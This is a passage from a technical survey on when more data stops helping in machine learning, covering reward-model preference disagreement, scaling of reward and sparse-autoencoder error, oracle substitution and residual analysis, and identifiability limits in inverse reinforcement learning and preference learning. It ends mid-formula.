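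The researchers then read samples of the divided pairs and sorted the disagreements by cause, allowing more than one cause per pair. Length was the most common cause, at 38% in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. Ambiguous prompts contributed to 20% and 22% of disagreements. Outright errors in a response, which one annotator may have missed or weighed differently, contributed to 14% and 24%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that factors such as style, complexity and unclear prompts influence over 75% of the disagreements. The samples were fairly small, and the researchers agreed only moderately when applying the categories, but errors in responses would have to be several times more common to overturn the conclusion.

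A ceiling of 84% therefore applies to predictors that see only the prompt and the two responses. If half of users like short answers and half like long ones, a single score for everyone can match no more than 50% of their choices between a short and a long answer. A model that also takes the user's identity as input could match all of them. A team trying to predict what each user wants shouldn't treat the missing 50% as noise, because it is a structural gap for any method that gives each response the same score for every user.

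Standard reward models also hide the problem. Zhang and colleagues found that these models scored one response above the other by about as much when annotators disagreed as when they agreed, even after training on every individual label instead of the majority vote. Predicting a distribution of rewards for each response, instead of a single number, improved the AUROC for distinguishing the two kinds of pairs by 0.16.

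### One training run, several curves

The largest published learning curves for reward models come from *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a project of Alibaba's Qwen team and Fudan University. The researchers collected about 15 million pairs of answers from the question-and-answer site StackExchange and treated the answer with more net votes as preferred. They trained language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters for a single pass over these pairs and measured the loss on separate test sets throughout training.

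Loss fell as a power law in the amount of data at every model size on adversarial tests. In these tests, the worse response contains a planted factual error or is well written but off the point. On tests with verifiable answers, such as mathematics and coding, the result depended on model size. The smallest model did not improve on any of the six tests, the 7-billion-parameter model improved slightly on two and got worse on some of the harder ones, and the largest improved on all six. A team that had run only the small models might have concluded that forum votes contain nothing useful about correctness, when the limit was in the models.

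On subjective tests, where the model must predict which response people or GPT-4 preferred, loss soon levelled off or rose at every model size. Wang and colleagues attribute this largely to style. Early in training, the model was right on 82% of the pairs in which voters preferred the longer answer, but on only 57% of those in which they preferred the shorter one. Accuracy on the shorter-answer pairs then rose steadily while accuracy on the others held, so the model was relying less on length. Favouring longer answers raises scores on some of the subjective tests, so a model that stops doing so will score lower on them.

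The explanation is plausible but incomplete. After the researchers adjusted the scores for length and formatting, the 72-billion-parameter model did beat the 7-billion one on most of the subjective tests, but more training data still brought no improvement. They leave the reason open, but suspect that the votes conflict with the test labels in other ways. Whatever the cause, a team that wants to catch flawed answers would have reason to gather more forum votes, but predicting chatbot users' preferences would require different labels.

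The training loss of the 72-billion-parameter model fell slowly and regularly until about 12.6 million pairs, when it dropped suddenly and the gradients, the signals that training uses to adjust the model, briefly spiked. Wang and colleagues think that the model had found a more general way to represent preferences, but they base this on the timing of the drop and the spike, which is suggestive at best. A curve fitted to the first 12 million pairs, 80% of the dataset, would not have predicted the drop, and none of the intervals described above would have allowed for it.

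Still, a team can't justify collecting more data just because a drop might come, since a later drop is always possible. A drop in training loss may also fail to reduce error against the target. It makes sense to treat a fitted floor as weaker evidence the further it extends beyond the data, and to ask whether anything about the task, such as a skill that only larger models have shown, gives a reason to expect a change.

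### When progress is possible but too slow

An effect size measures how large a difference is, which a learning curve can easily obscure. Researchers usually draw the horizontal axis on a logarithmic scale, where each equal step to the right adds ten times as many examples as the one before. In the earlier example with a floor of 0.08, going from 10,000 to 100,000 examples lowers the error by 0.014, and going on to a million lowers it by another 0.004. If the smallest gain that matters is 0.01, only the first increase is worth considering.

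*CDRRM* (2026) describes a method in which one model writes criteria for judging a response and another applies them. Increasing the first model's training data from 1,000 to 12,000 examples raised the average score from 85.6 to 86.0, a 0.4-point gain that would change few decisions.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, show how severe diminishing returns can be even when the labels come from the target itself. They asked how much a chatbot's true reward can rise when developers train a reward model on M comparisons and then use it to improve the chatbot. Developers normally limit how far the chatbot may move from its original behaviour, because pushing too hard against an imperfect reward model eventually makes the true reward fall. If K is that limit, measured as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, the achievable gain grows roughly as

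√min(log M, K)

The logarithm arises because improving a chatbot resembles picking the best of many candidates. If rewards follow a bell curve, the best of m random responses is about √(2 log m) standard deviations above the average, and M comparisons involve at most 2M responses. Aouad and colleagues prove that, in their model, no training method can beat a bound of this form, even with noiseless labels, and that a suitable choice of comparisons comes within a constant factor of it.

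If data are the limit, so that log M is smaller than K, doubling the gain requires making log M four times as large, which means raising M to the fourth power. Starting from 300,000 comparisons, that is 300,000⁴, or about 8×10²¹. Adding comparisons is therefore futile, even though this curve has no floor and the reward model is aimed at the right quantity.

Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of human judgement to label between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They trained smaller reward models on these labels and used them to choose among up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. For the smallest model, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the best achievable gain, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. But log M explained 99.0%, so it fit almost as well as √log M, the form predicted by theory. Paired tests favoured √log M only for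 the two larger models trained on noise-free labels.

Those forms extrapolate very differently. If the gain grew as log M, doubling it would take 300,000², or 90 billion, comparisons instead of 8×10²¹. The fitted curves also include a constant, so neither figure is a forecast for these particular models. But collecting 90 billion human comparisons is also infeasible, so the practical conclusion is the same under either form.

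The weak point in the proof by Aouad and colleagues is its assumption that the rewards of different responses are independent, so that a comparison gives no information about responses outside it, whereas real reward models are useful because they generalize. The experiments still produced the predicted pattern with new prompts and unequally shaped reward distributions, which is some reassurance. But they did not test human labels or comparisons chosen using earlier results, and a cleverer choice of comparisons might do better.

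### The constant in SAE scaling

In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI trained SAEs with up to 16 million learned directions on the activations of GPT-4. Unexpectedly, their curves fit much better when they added a constant to the power law to represent a floor on the error. They suggested that the activations might contain unstructured noise, or some other structure that a sum of a few directions captures poorly.

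Their formula gives a floor that depends on k, the number of directions an SAE may use for each input. The floor is about 0.20 of the variance in the activations for k = 32 and 0.18 for k = 128. Using more directions per input lowers the floor, but adding directions to the SAE at a given k cannot get below it. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) also found that a power law with a constant fits best. For one layer of Gemma 2 9B, the unexplained share of the variance was 0.186 + 2.708·(width)^(−0.317), or 0.31 at 16,384 directions and 0.22 at a million. Another 64-fold increase in width would lower it only to about 0.195.

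The figure of 0.186 is extrapolated, so it may not measure a part of the network that SAEs can never explain. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) caution that an extrapolated constant is "not a proved irreducible error for all recovery methods". Gao and colleagues had themselves pointed out that an SAE with infinitely many directions could reconstruct every activation perfectly using one direction at a time, by having a direction for every possible activation. The error of the best possible SAE must then eventually fall below any positive constant, though perhaps only at widths nobody could build. Reaching zero error this way would not be a success, because such an SAE would explain nothing.

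Zaher and colleagues propose that the floor comes from curvature. If activations lie on a curved surface, a few straight directions can only approximate it. In their artificial data, the widest SAEs they trained had more error on more strongly curved surfaces and reconstructed flat ones almost perfectly. They do not equate the error at that width with the limit, and they leave open whether the floor in real models would persist at infinite width.

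Training on more data is a separate refinement from adding more directions. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (October 2026), Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues trained four kinds of SAE on three language models with 5 million, 25 million or 50 million tokens (word fragments), and compared each with an SAE trained on 500 million. At 25 million tokens, reconstruction was generally very close to that of the 500-million-token SAE, and even at 5 million the gap was modest. Most of the usual training data therefore improves reconstruction very little.

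Several other measures moved up and down as data increased, and some of the smaller SAEs beat the reference. Part of this is probably noise in the benchmark. Shi and colleagues summarize an audit by Chanin, who repeated the same evaluations on an unchanged SAE. The standard deviation of the scores ranged from 0.2% to 23% of their average, depending on the metric. When two SAEs were scored once each, Chanin counted a difference as reliable only if it was at least about 3.9 standard deviations. For the noisiest metric, that is about 90% of the average score, so a single comparison would miss almost any improvement anyone is likely to make.

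Ghosh and colleagues also measured the share of individual features that closely matched a feature in the reference SAE, and it was still rising. For one design on Gemma 2 2B, it rose from 2.2% at 5 million tokens to 16.9% at 25 million and 28.9% at 50 million. A researcher who needs good reconstructions could stop early, but one who wants to study particular features would be stopping while the share was still rising quickly. A close match to the reference does not prove that a feature is real, and the share may never approach 100%, because SAEs trained on identical data disagree with each other, which puts a kind of noise ceiling on this measure too.

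## Finding the faulty part by substitution and residual analysis

A learning curve that levels off above the tolerance does not show which part of the method is at fault. A team can narrow this down by replacing one part with a perfect version to see whether the error disappears, looking for patterns in the remaining error, and checking whether a method that cannot have learned the target scores just as well. These tests usually cost less than another large training run, but any of them can give misleading results.

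### Cheating on one part

In *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process*, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt recommends oracle substitution, which means building a prototype that cheats on one component. The prototype might look at the test set or use information that won't be available after deployment. Its score is an upper bound on what the system could achieve with a version of that component that doesn't cheat, if the rest of the system stayed the same.

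Suppose a monitor for deception has two parts. A language model picks out the relevant turns of a long conversation, and a probe classifies them. The monitor catches 60 of 100 deceptive conversations, and the company needs 90. The team asks people to pick the turns instead. If the monitor now catches 92, the language model's choice of turns was the problem. If it catches 61, picking better turns will not help while the probe stays the same, and the team should look at the probe and its labels.

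The second result does not rule out a fault in the language model. Perhaps a perfect probe would also add only three cases when it reads the original turns, while perfect turns and a perfect probe together would catch 95. Testing one substitution at a time would then make both parts seem to work, so the team should also test them together.

The people picking turns may also supply more than the missing part. If they know which conversations are deceptive, they will tend to choose incriminating turns from those and dull ones from the rest, which leaks the labels to the probe. No component that works without the labels could then reach 92. The team can prevent this by hiding the labels from the people picking turns.

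Steinhardt adds that cheating can be counterproductive when the main uncertainty is whether anyone can build the component at all. It then makes more sense to build that component first and cheat on everything else.

### An SAE's dictionary and its encoder

An SAE has a dictionary, which is its list of learned directions, and an encoder, which computes in a single pass how strongly each direction is active. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, tested the two parts separately. They generated artificial activations from 50 to 10,000 known features, always using fewer dimensions than features. As a perfect dictionary, they used the true directions. As a better encoder, they used FISTA, a standard algorithm that takes one activation vector x at a time and repeatedly adjusts the strengths z to minimize

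½‖x − (z₁d₁ + … + zₘdₘ)‖² + λ(|z₁| + … + |zₘ|)

where λ sets how strongly it favours using few directions. They scored each combination by the average correlation between the computed strengths and the true ones, after pairing learned features with true features in the best way. A perfect score is 1.

| Dictionary | What computes the strengths | Recovery score |
|---|---|---|
| Learned by the SAE | The SAE's encoder | about 0.15–0.4 |
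| Learned by the SAE | FISTA | about 0.15–0.4 |
| Learned by a classical method | FISTA | about 0.75–0.95, but 0.3 with 10,000 features |
| True directions | FISTA | at least 0.95, or 0.83 on new combinations of features |

Replacing the encoder made almost no difference, while FISTA with the true dictionary recovered nearly everything, so the main fault is in the learned dictionary. The classical method learned its dictionary from the same kind of data, without being given the true directions, by alternating between running FISTA and adjusting the directions. On the smaller problems, the obstacle was therefore how SAEs are trained, not a lack of information in the data.

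More data did not fix the SAEs either. With 100 features, the classical method's score rose from about 0.5 on 100 training examples to 0.98 on 1,000. Two SAE designs levelled off at 0.35 to 0.45 even with 100,000 examples, and a third design got worse as the data increased.

Steinhardt warns that a failed experiment rules out only the implementation someone tried, and the encoder swap could have failed because FISTA had a bad setting. Barin-Pacela and colleagues checked this by varying λ over three orders of magnitude. With 5,000 features, the best setting raised the score from about 0.25 to 0.4 for some SAEs, still far below the 0.95 possible with the true dictionary. In a narrower substitution, they kept the SAE's directions but gave them the true lengths. This made no difference, so the directions themselves were wrong.

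One SAE design, TopK, does not fit the pattern on small problems. It keeps a fixed number of the strongest directions for each input and sets the rest to zero. With 100 features, its directions were close to the true ones, and FISTA scored about 0.87 with its dictionary. In the experiment on training data, also with 100 features, the complete TopK SAE scored no more than about 0.45. This suggests its encoder caused much of the loss, so a diagnosis for one design may not hold for another.

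The encoders of the other designs also made errors. With 5,000 features, ten of them active, a standard SAE switched on about 120 directions per input, and only about 1% of those were right. Barin-Pacela and colleagues did not include a method that combines the true dictionary with a one-pass encoder, which would show how much error the encoder causes by itself.

The true dictionary also supplies more than a better training method could. In the runs with 10,000 features, each of the 5,000 training examples had ten active features, so each feature appeared only about five times. The oracle result proves that FISTA can recover the features when given their directions, but it does not prove that any method could learn 10,000 directions from so few appearances. Barin-Pacela and colleagues conclude that learning large dictionaries is the central open problem. They may be right, but they varied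 the amount of data only for 100 features, so the classical method's failure at 10,000 may be partly due to estimation error.

The oracle also had the advantage of enough dimensions for FISTA to work. FISTA needs roughly 2k·ln(m/k) dimensions to recover m features when k are active. For 100 features with ten active, that is 46, and the experiments on training data used 47. With many fewer dimensions, FISTA fails even with the true directions, so a better dictionary would not be enough. Nobody knows how many features a real language model has or how many are active at once.

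For the same reason, nobody can substitute the true dictionary in a real model. Barin-Pacela and colleagues instead trained classifiers on each method's output for eight text-classification datasets. On Gemma 2 2B, average accuracy was 95.8% with the classical method, 94.6% with a TopK SAE, and 95.6% with the raw activations. On the smaller Pythia-70M, the figures were 92.4%, 92.2% and 92.2%. The classical method beat the SAE on all eight datasets with Gemma, as expected from the artificial experiments. But a classifier can do well even when individual features are wrong, and these tests did not deliberately include new combinations of concepts. The results show that the classical method is practical with 16,384 directions, but they only weakly support the diagnosis.

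### Patterns in what the SAE leaves out

Residual analysis does not need the true features. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, the researchers took an SAE's error on each activation vector and asked how much of it they could predict from the vector itself:

error(x) = x − SAE(x) = Bx + remainder(x)

B is the matrix that best predicts the error, which they fitted on 150,000 activations and tested on 97,000 others. They then measured how much of the activations the SAE and B together fail to explain:

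unexplained share = 1 − R²(x, SAE(x) + Bx)

R² is the share of variance that a prediction accounts for. The split is useful because different faults produce different kinds of error. If an SAE lacks a direction for some feature, and that direction is perpendicular to all the others, the error is the part of x that lies along it, which a matrix can compute. When the SAE has the direction but its encoder wrongly switches it off, the error depends on a threshold, which no matrix can reproduce.

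Across the SAEs they examined, B predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, with lower proportions for wider SAEs. In the middle layers of two Gemma 2 models, the unpredicted remainder stayed roughly constant as width grew at a fixed sparsity, so adding directions shrank only the predictable part. The researchers infer that the predictable part contains the additional features that wider SAEs learn, and that widening may never remove the remainder.

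A better encoder did not remove the remainder either. Keeping each SAE's dictionary and searching for the best feature strengths for each input separately reduced the unexplained variance by 3% to 5%, but the remainder hardly changed. This result, from a real language model, agrees with the encoder swap by Barin-Pacela and colleagues.

The inference is still uncertain. In other layers the remainder did fall somewhat as SAE width increased, though few SAEs were available there. The two parts of the error also differ less than one would expect if the remainder contained no missing features. A new SAE trained on each part left 54% of the variance unexplained for the predictable part and 59% for the remainder.

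They also tried the method on artificial data where they controlled the errors. They used an SAE's reconstructions as inputs, then added noise either to the inputs, to imitate structure too dense for an SAE, or to the outputs, to imitate the SAE's own mistakes. Their estimates of the two kinds of error correlated with the amounts of noise at 0.98 and 0.90. The method failed when they replaced the reconstructions with sums of random directions. The remainder should have stayed constant as the number of missing features changed, but it varied even without noise. The split therefore depends on how the features are arranged, which researchers do not know for a real model.

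A small remainder also does not show that an SAE is good. An SAE that always returned zero would have an error equal to x, which B could predict perfectly, leaving no remainder. A wider SAE would not necessarily learn the predictable part of the error, either. The constant in the SAE scaling curve lies above the remainder, so if both trends continue, some predictable error will persist at any width. This error may come from dense structure that a few directions cannot capture, in which case a separate dense component would help more than extra width.

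Even an optimal dictionary can leave patterns in the residual, so a pattern there does not prove that training was poor. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, worked out which patterns can remain. Adding a missing feature to the strengths of an existing direction improves the reconstruction but increases the sparsity penalty. If the missing feature varies widely while that direction is inactive, the penalty outweighs the gain, and the feature can stay in the residual. A heavier penalty allows more to stay there.

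Features that depend on each other behave differently. A "labrador" feature is active only when "dog" is, so an optimal dictionary with a "dog" direction has to include "labrador" in that direction and cannot leave it in the residual. If such a feature does appear in the residual, the dictionary is not optimal for the data, either because training stopped too early or because someone is using the SAE on data that differ from its training data.

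Dorrell used an SAE for GPT-2 small to test a related condition on which features can coexist in an optimal dictionary. None of 14 million feature pairs violated it on the kind of web text used in training. Some pairs violated it on French and German Wikipedia and on code, and the residuals for code also contained patterns that an optimal dictionary would have absorbed. The conditions are therefore an easy way to check whether an SAE suits new data. Passing the check is weak evidence, because a poor dictionary can also satisfy the conditions, and Dorrell derived them for an idealized SAE with a perfect encoder.

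### A baseline that cannot have learned the features

Substitution and residual analysis both rely on a score, which may itself be wrong. A team can test the score by applying it to a version of its method that cannot have learned the target. Steinhardt describes simple baselines as the counterpart to ceilings because together they give the range in which a result should fall. Control tasks for probes apply the same idea.

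Korznikov and colleagues had good reason to doubt the usual scores for SAEs. They had tried four designs on artificial data with known features, and three of them reconstructed the data well but missed over 90% of the features. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Almost all the features that the SAEs found were among the most frequent, but rarity did not fully explain the misses. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while the other three designs recovered almost none and still explained about 67% of the variance.

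To test the scores on real language models, they trained SAEs with one part held at or near its random starting values. The table gives their results for one design on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. The classification test uses the single most informative direction for each concept, and random guessing would score 0.5. The editing test checks whether changing an SAE's strengths can alter one fact about a subject, such as the country a city is in, without changing other facts about it.

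| SAE | Variance explained | Classification | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Directions kept close to random starting points | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Directions fixed at random | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match trained SAEs and that current scores cannot show that an SAE has learned real features. The classification result is their strongest evidence. A baseline with fixed random directions scored within 0.03 of the trained SAE, probably because some of its 73,728 random directions will correlate with almost any concept by chance.

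"Match" is too strong for the results as a whole. No single baseline comes close on all three measures, and fixed random directions do much worse at reconstruction and editing. Across 30 comparisons covering three layers and two SAE designs, the trained SAE was significantly better at explaining variance in all 30, at classification in 21 and at editing in 20. Each comparison had only three training runs per SAE, and Korznikov and colleagues did not test for equivalence where the difference was not significant.

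The baseline that does best at editing is also the least random. Its directions must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a starting point has almost no chance of being that close to a given feature, and argue that the baseline could only have found real features by luck. But a direction can stay within the limit and still turn a long way towards a feature. Mixing 0.8 of a random direction with 0.6 of a feature perpendicular to it gives a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the feature. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, the closest of 73,728 random directions would reach only about 0.1. So this baseline may have learned a lot about the features, and its editing score of 0.728 does not show that the editing test is uninformative. The score fell to 0.681 with a stricter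 limit of 0.95, but even that limit allows a similarity of about 0.3 with a feature.

If a baseline scores as well as the method being tested, the score is unreliable, but the method may still work. Korznikov and colleagues say that their results are a critique of evaluation and not a verdict on SAEs, but they do not apply this consistently to TopK. TopK's baselines on Gemma were also competitive with the trained version, and they conclude that its success on artificial data does not carry over to real models. But if the scores cannot detect real features, they cannot show that TopK failed to find them. TopK also recovered features best on a separate artificial benchmark with more realistic correlations.

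They recommend that anyone proposing a new SAE train all three baselines on the same data, repeat the runs with several seeds, and report the gap on each measure separately. Fixed random directions are the most useful of the three for judging whether a dictionary has learned anything, because they cannot move towards a feature during training.

### From symptom to repair

The table applies the three tests to SAEs, but most rows also apply to other methods with separable parts. It lists the most likely faults, and a team should confirm a fault with a small trial of the repair before attempting the full version.

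| Symptom | Likely fault | Change to try |
|---|---|---|
| The score stays low even with a perfect version of one part | Another part, the labels or the test | Substitute the other parts, alone and together |
| The true dictionary closes the gap, but a better encoder on the learned dictionary does not | The learned dictionary | A different training method, or more data if each feature appears only a few times |
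| A better encoder on the same dictionary closes the gap | The encoder | A larger encoder, or a separate search for each input |
| A matrix predicts much of the error, and that part shrinks as the SAE widens | Missing features | More directions |
| A matrix predicts much of the error, but that part stops shrinking | Dense structure | A separate dense component |
| The remainder stays constant despite more directions and a better encoder | The dictionary, or the assumption that activations are sums of a few directions | A different training method, then a different model of the activations |
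| The residual contains patterns that an optimal dictionary would absorb | Unfinished training, or data unlike the training data | Longer training, or retraining on the data in use |
| A baseline with fixed random directions scores as well as the trained SAE | The score | A test with known features, or a task that the baseline fails |

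## Reward models that fit the data and miss the preference

Some researchers hope that a machine could learn what people want by watching what they do. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) takes a record of someone's actions and searches for a reward function (a score for each action in each situation) that would make those actions sensible. Even unlimited observation does not solve this problem, for reasons that also apply to reward models.

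In a post for the AI Alignment Forum's sequence on value learning, Paul Christiano describes an "easy goal inference problem". A researcher has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and must find any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. Christiano considers this problem wide open, even though the complete table eliminates estimation error.

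People make mistakes, and a system that reproduces the table exactly will repeat them. To do better than the person, the system needs a model of which actions are errors, and that model determines everything it does differently. Christiano therefore calls the error model "the main affair". Predictive accuracy cannot guide the choice of error model, because a perfectly accurate model of the person only imitates the person. In narrow tasks such as driving, people are close enough to rational for a simple error model to work. Christiano doubts that this will hold for designing a city or running a company.

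In the same sequence, machine-learning researchers Steinhardt and Evans show how a wrong model of human error can lead to wrong inferences about preferences. In their example, Alice has nine days to write a paper and leaves it until the last day. One model assumes that she is rational apart from random slips. After she has relaxed for six days, it assigns a very high probability to the paper being worth less to her than the effort of writing it. When she finally writes it, the model can only explain her behavior over the nine days as noise, and its estimate returns to roughly where it started. A second model allows for hyperbolic discounting, a tendency to overweight immediate costs, and never assigns a high probability to Alice not caring about the paper.

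Good predictions can also hide the error. Suppose someone does 99 days of boring work to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring work predicts 99% of the days correctly. A model that includes the goal could get all of them right, but a few small mistakes about how the person plans would give it the lower score. Steinhardt and Evans concede that finer details, such as what exactly the person studies, might favour the correct model, but add that simple models have sometimes beaten ones closer to the underlying mechanism. For example, word-sequence models predicted text better than models built on grammar.

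### Explanations that behaviour cannot separate

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour does not contain enough information to learn both the reward function and the error model. They explain a person's behaviour with a reward function R and a planner p. The planner turns any reward function into a policy, which is a rule for what to do in each situation. The explanation fits if p(R) = π, where π is the person's actual policy.

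For any planner p, let −p be the planner that does with each reward function what p would do with its negative. Then

(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π

If p is rational and picks the action with the highest reward, −p is anti-rational and picks the one with the lowest. Someone who always chooses tea over coffee may like tea and choose well, or hate tea and choose as badly as possible. Both explanations predict the same choice in every situation. Asking the person doesn't help, because answering is also an action, and an anti-rational person who hates tea would say they like it.

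When theories fit equally well, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of the object. Adding two negations turns a program for (p, R) into a program for (−p, −R), so the two pairs are almost equally simple.

Some absurd explanations are close to the simplest possible. Applying the planner p to the reward R produces the policy π, so no explanation that fits can be much simpler than π. A short program can turn π into an absurd explanation, such as a planner that follows π whatever the reward is, paired with a reward of zero everywhere. Another pairs a planner that takes the highest immediate reward with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else. A reasonable explanation has to specify a great many biases, such as how much an irrelevant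 number shifts what someone will pay for chocolate. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this makes reasonable explanations more complex than the absurd ones, but they offer this only as a conjecture, and the symmetry between R and −R does not depend on it.

The results depend on the programming language, since someone could design one in which the reasonable explanation is the shortest program. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such cases by requiring that basic operations like negation be short, which seems a mild condition. They do not predict that real systems will learn −R. People infer each other's preferences all the time and often agree, so they must share assumptions about rationality that did not come from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions.

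Every reward model relies on an assumption about how annotators' choices relate to their preferences. The Bradley–Terry formula assumes that annotators choose better responses more often than worse ones, which rules out −R, the reward function with its sign reversed. It doesn't establish how much else the comparisons can determine, or what happens if annotators don't choose that way.

### What comparisons can identify

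*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out what can be learned about a reward function from unlimited data of various kinds. It considers an agent that moves through a series of states and collects a reward at each step. For each kind of data, the paper groups the reward functions that would produce identical data. The data are good enough for a given use if all the functions in a group give the same result when used that way.

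If annotators follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly and compare stretches of behaviour of every length, including single steps, unlimited comparisons determine the reward of every step that can occur. Comparing only complete runs leaves some differences in reward undetected, such as a bonus that the agent gains on entering a state and loses on leaving it. These differences do not affect which policy is best.

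Under the formula, the size of the majority shows how much better one option is, but annotators who never make mistakes don't reveal this, because they always choose the better option, however small the difference. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives an example. An agent can take a safe option worth 0 or a gamble with an even chance of losing 10 or winning a prize. An annotator who never makes mistakes ranks the prize above the safe option and the safe option above the loss, whether the prize is worth 11 or 9. But the gamble is worth 0.5 on average if the prize is 11 and −0.5 if it is 9, so the agent should gamble only in the first case, and no number of comparisons between outcomes can show which case it is in.

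Noise in annotators' choices removes this ambiguity in theory, but may require a very large number of labels. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, an annotator would wrongly prefer the safe option to a prize of 11 about once in 60,000 comparisons, and to a prize of 9 about once in 8,100. Distinguishing the two would take tens of thousands of comparisons of this pair, unless the dataset also included outcomes with values in between. Skalse and colleagues stress that their result depends heavily on the exact form of the noise. If annotators make mistakes at different rates from those the formula predicts, the fitted model will have the wrong differences in reward. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) therefore analyses ambiguity and false assumptions about behaviour in one framework.

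A reward function that is good enough in one environment may fail in another. Watching an expert reveals at most the average reward of an action over its possible outcomes. Suppose an action leads to X or Y with equal probability. Rewards of 0 for both give the same average as 100 for X and −100 for Y, so the expert would behave the same way under either reward function. If the action always leads to Y in a new environment, it is harmless under the first reward function and very bad under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that the learned reward can take any value wherever the new environment works differently. Comparisons of single steps avoid this problem, but they give no information about steps that were impossible during training.

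### When annotators want different things

The theorems so far assume that a single reward function underlies the labels. Zhang and colleagues found that annotators often disagree for reasons other than error, and pooling their choices can reverse the ranking a developer wants.

Suppose 51% of users prefer response A to response B by 1 unit and 49% prefer B by 10. On average, B is better by 0.49 × 10 − 0.51 × 1 = 4.39 units. If annotators resemble users and always choose the response they like better, A wins 51% of comparisons, and the fitted reward is higher for A by log(0.51/0.49), or 0.04. More data makes this wrong ranking more likely, because the chance that B gets the majority by luck falls from about one in four with 1,000 labels to about 2% with 10,000 and practically zero with 100,000.

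The outcome would be different if each annotator followed the Bradley–Terry formula. Those who prefer A by 1 unit would choose it only 73% of the time, while the others would almost never choose it. A would win 37% of comparisons, and B would rank first. But if all the preferences were five times as strong, annotators would choose more consistently, and A would win 50.7% of comparisons and rank first. A team therefore needs to know how reliably annotators act on weak preferences before it can infer anything about average benefit from a majority.

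With more than two responses, the standard fit ranks them by how often each beats the others on average, a rule called the Borda count. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, attribute this result to Siththaranjan and colleagues (2024), who also showed that pooling people with different hidden circumstances can give results very unlike average utility. Recording who made each choice, or how strong the preference was, would help. But a developer who averages over users must also decide how one person's units of utility compare with another's, and cannot determine that from choices alone.

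Sometimes no single score can fit the pooled choices. Dong and colleagues give an example in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two-thirds of the time. Three equal groups with the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B would produce this pattern. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a two-thirds preference means a score lead of log 2, so adding the three leads would put A ahead of itself by 3 log 2, which is impossible. Any ranking agrees with the majority on at most two of the three pairs and so matches at most 56% of the labels, while a predictor that treats each pair separately would match 67%.

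Dong and colleagues split a reward model's excess loss (the part not due to label noise) into two terms. The first arises when the model's features don't distinguish certain responses, and the second when no single score fits the preferences that the features reveal. Richer features reduce the first term but can increase the second. In their experiments, the total was often lowest with a moderate number of features. That probably reflects limits in the fitting, because a model with richer features could always ignore the extra ones and do no worse. Once the features are rich enough, the remaining excess loss is structural for any method that gives each response one score. A team can estimate this remainder by training a second model to judge pairs directly and measuring how much it outperforms the reward model on new comparisons.

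### Two worlds with the same labels

Annotators can also agree with each other and be wrong, for example about answers that are hard to check. Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, a working paper, tries to calculate what this costs. Gaikwad imagines two possible worlds whose true rewards differ only on a set of hard prompts. Three parameters describe the problem:

- α is the share of prompts that are hard.
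- ε is the strength of the bias on hard prompts. Labels favour the truly better answer with probability ½ + ε in one world and ½ − ε in the other.
- γ is the average reward that a system loses by following the best policy for the wrong world.

Gaikwad's result is that, after n labels, the expected loss in the worse of the two worlds is at least

(γ/4) × exp(−nακ), where κ = 4ε × artanh(2ε), or roughly 8ε²

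If 5% of prompts are hard and ε is 0.1, this lower bound falls to a hundredth of its starting value after about 1,140 labels. Taken at face value, the formula describes a shortage of data rather than the permanent gap suggested by the paper's subtitle, "Why the Gap Always Wins".

Gaikwad's remedy is a calibration oracle that identifies the hard prompts so the system can take a majority vote on them. To reduce the loss to η, the system must draw about log(γ/η)/(2αε²) prompts. With the same numbers and η set to 1% of γ, this is about 4,600 prompts, of which only 230 need labels. The oracle reduces labelling, but the number of prompts depends on α and ε in nearly the same way as in the lower bound. So the two formulas do not show that the oracle makes an impossible problem solvable.

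The set-up implies something stronger than Gaikwad's bound. Suppose a hard prompt has two answers, with A better in the first world and B better in the second. In the first world, annotators choose A with probability ½ + ε. In the second, they choose B with probability ½ − ε, so they again choose A with probability ½ + ε, and the labels look the same in both worlds. Gaikwad's proof treats each label as a record of whether the annotator was right, which the system could know only if it already knew the better answer. With ordinary labels and equal stakes in the two worlds, the system loses at least γ/2 in one of them, however many labels it collects. Knowing which prompts are hard does not help, because the majority vote favours A in both worlds.

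A few labels from a source of known reliability would help. If experts pick the better answer 90% of the time, the majority vote of 15 expert comparisons identifies the right world with more than 99% probability. This assumes that a single bias affects all the hard prompts, and if there are several, each needs its own check.

### Too much optimization

A wrong reward model causes harm when developers train a chatbot against it. They usually maximize

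average reward − τ × KL

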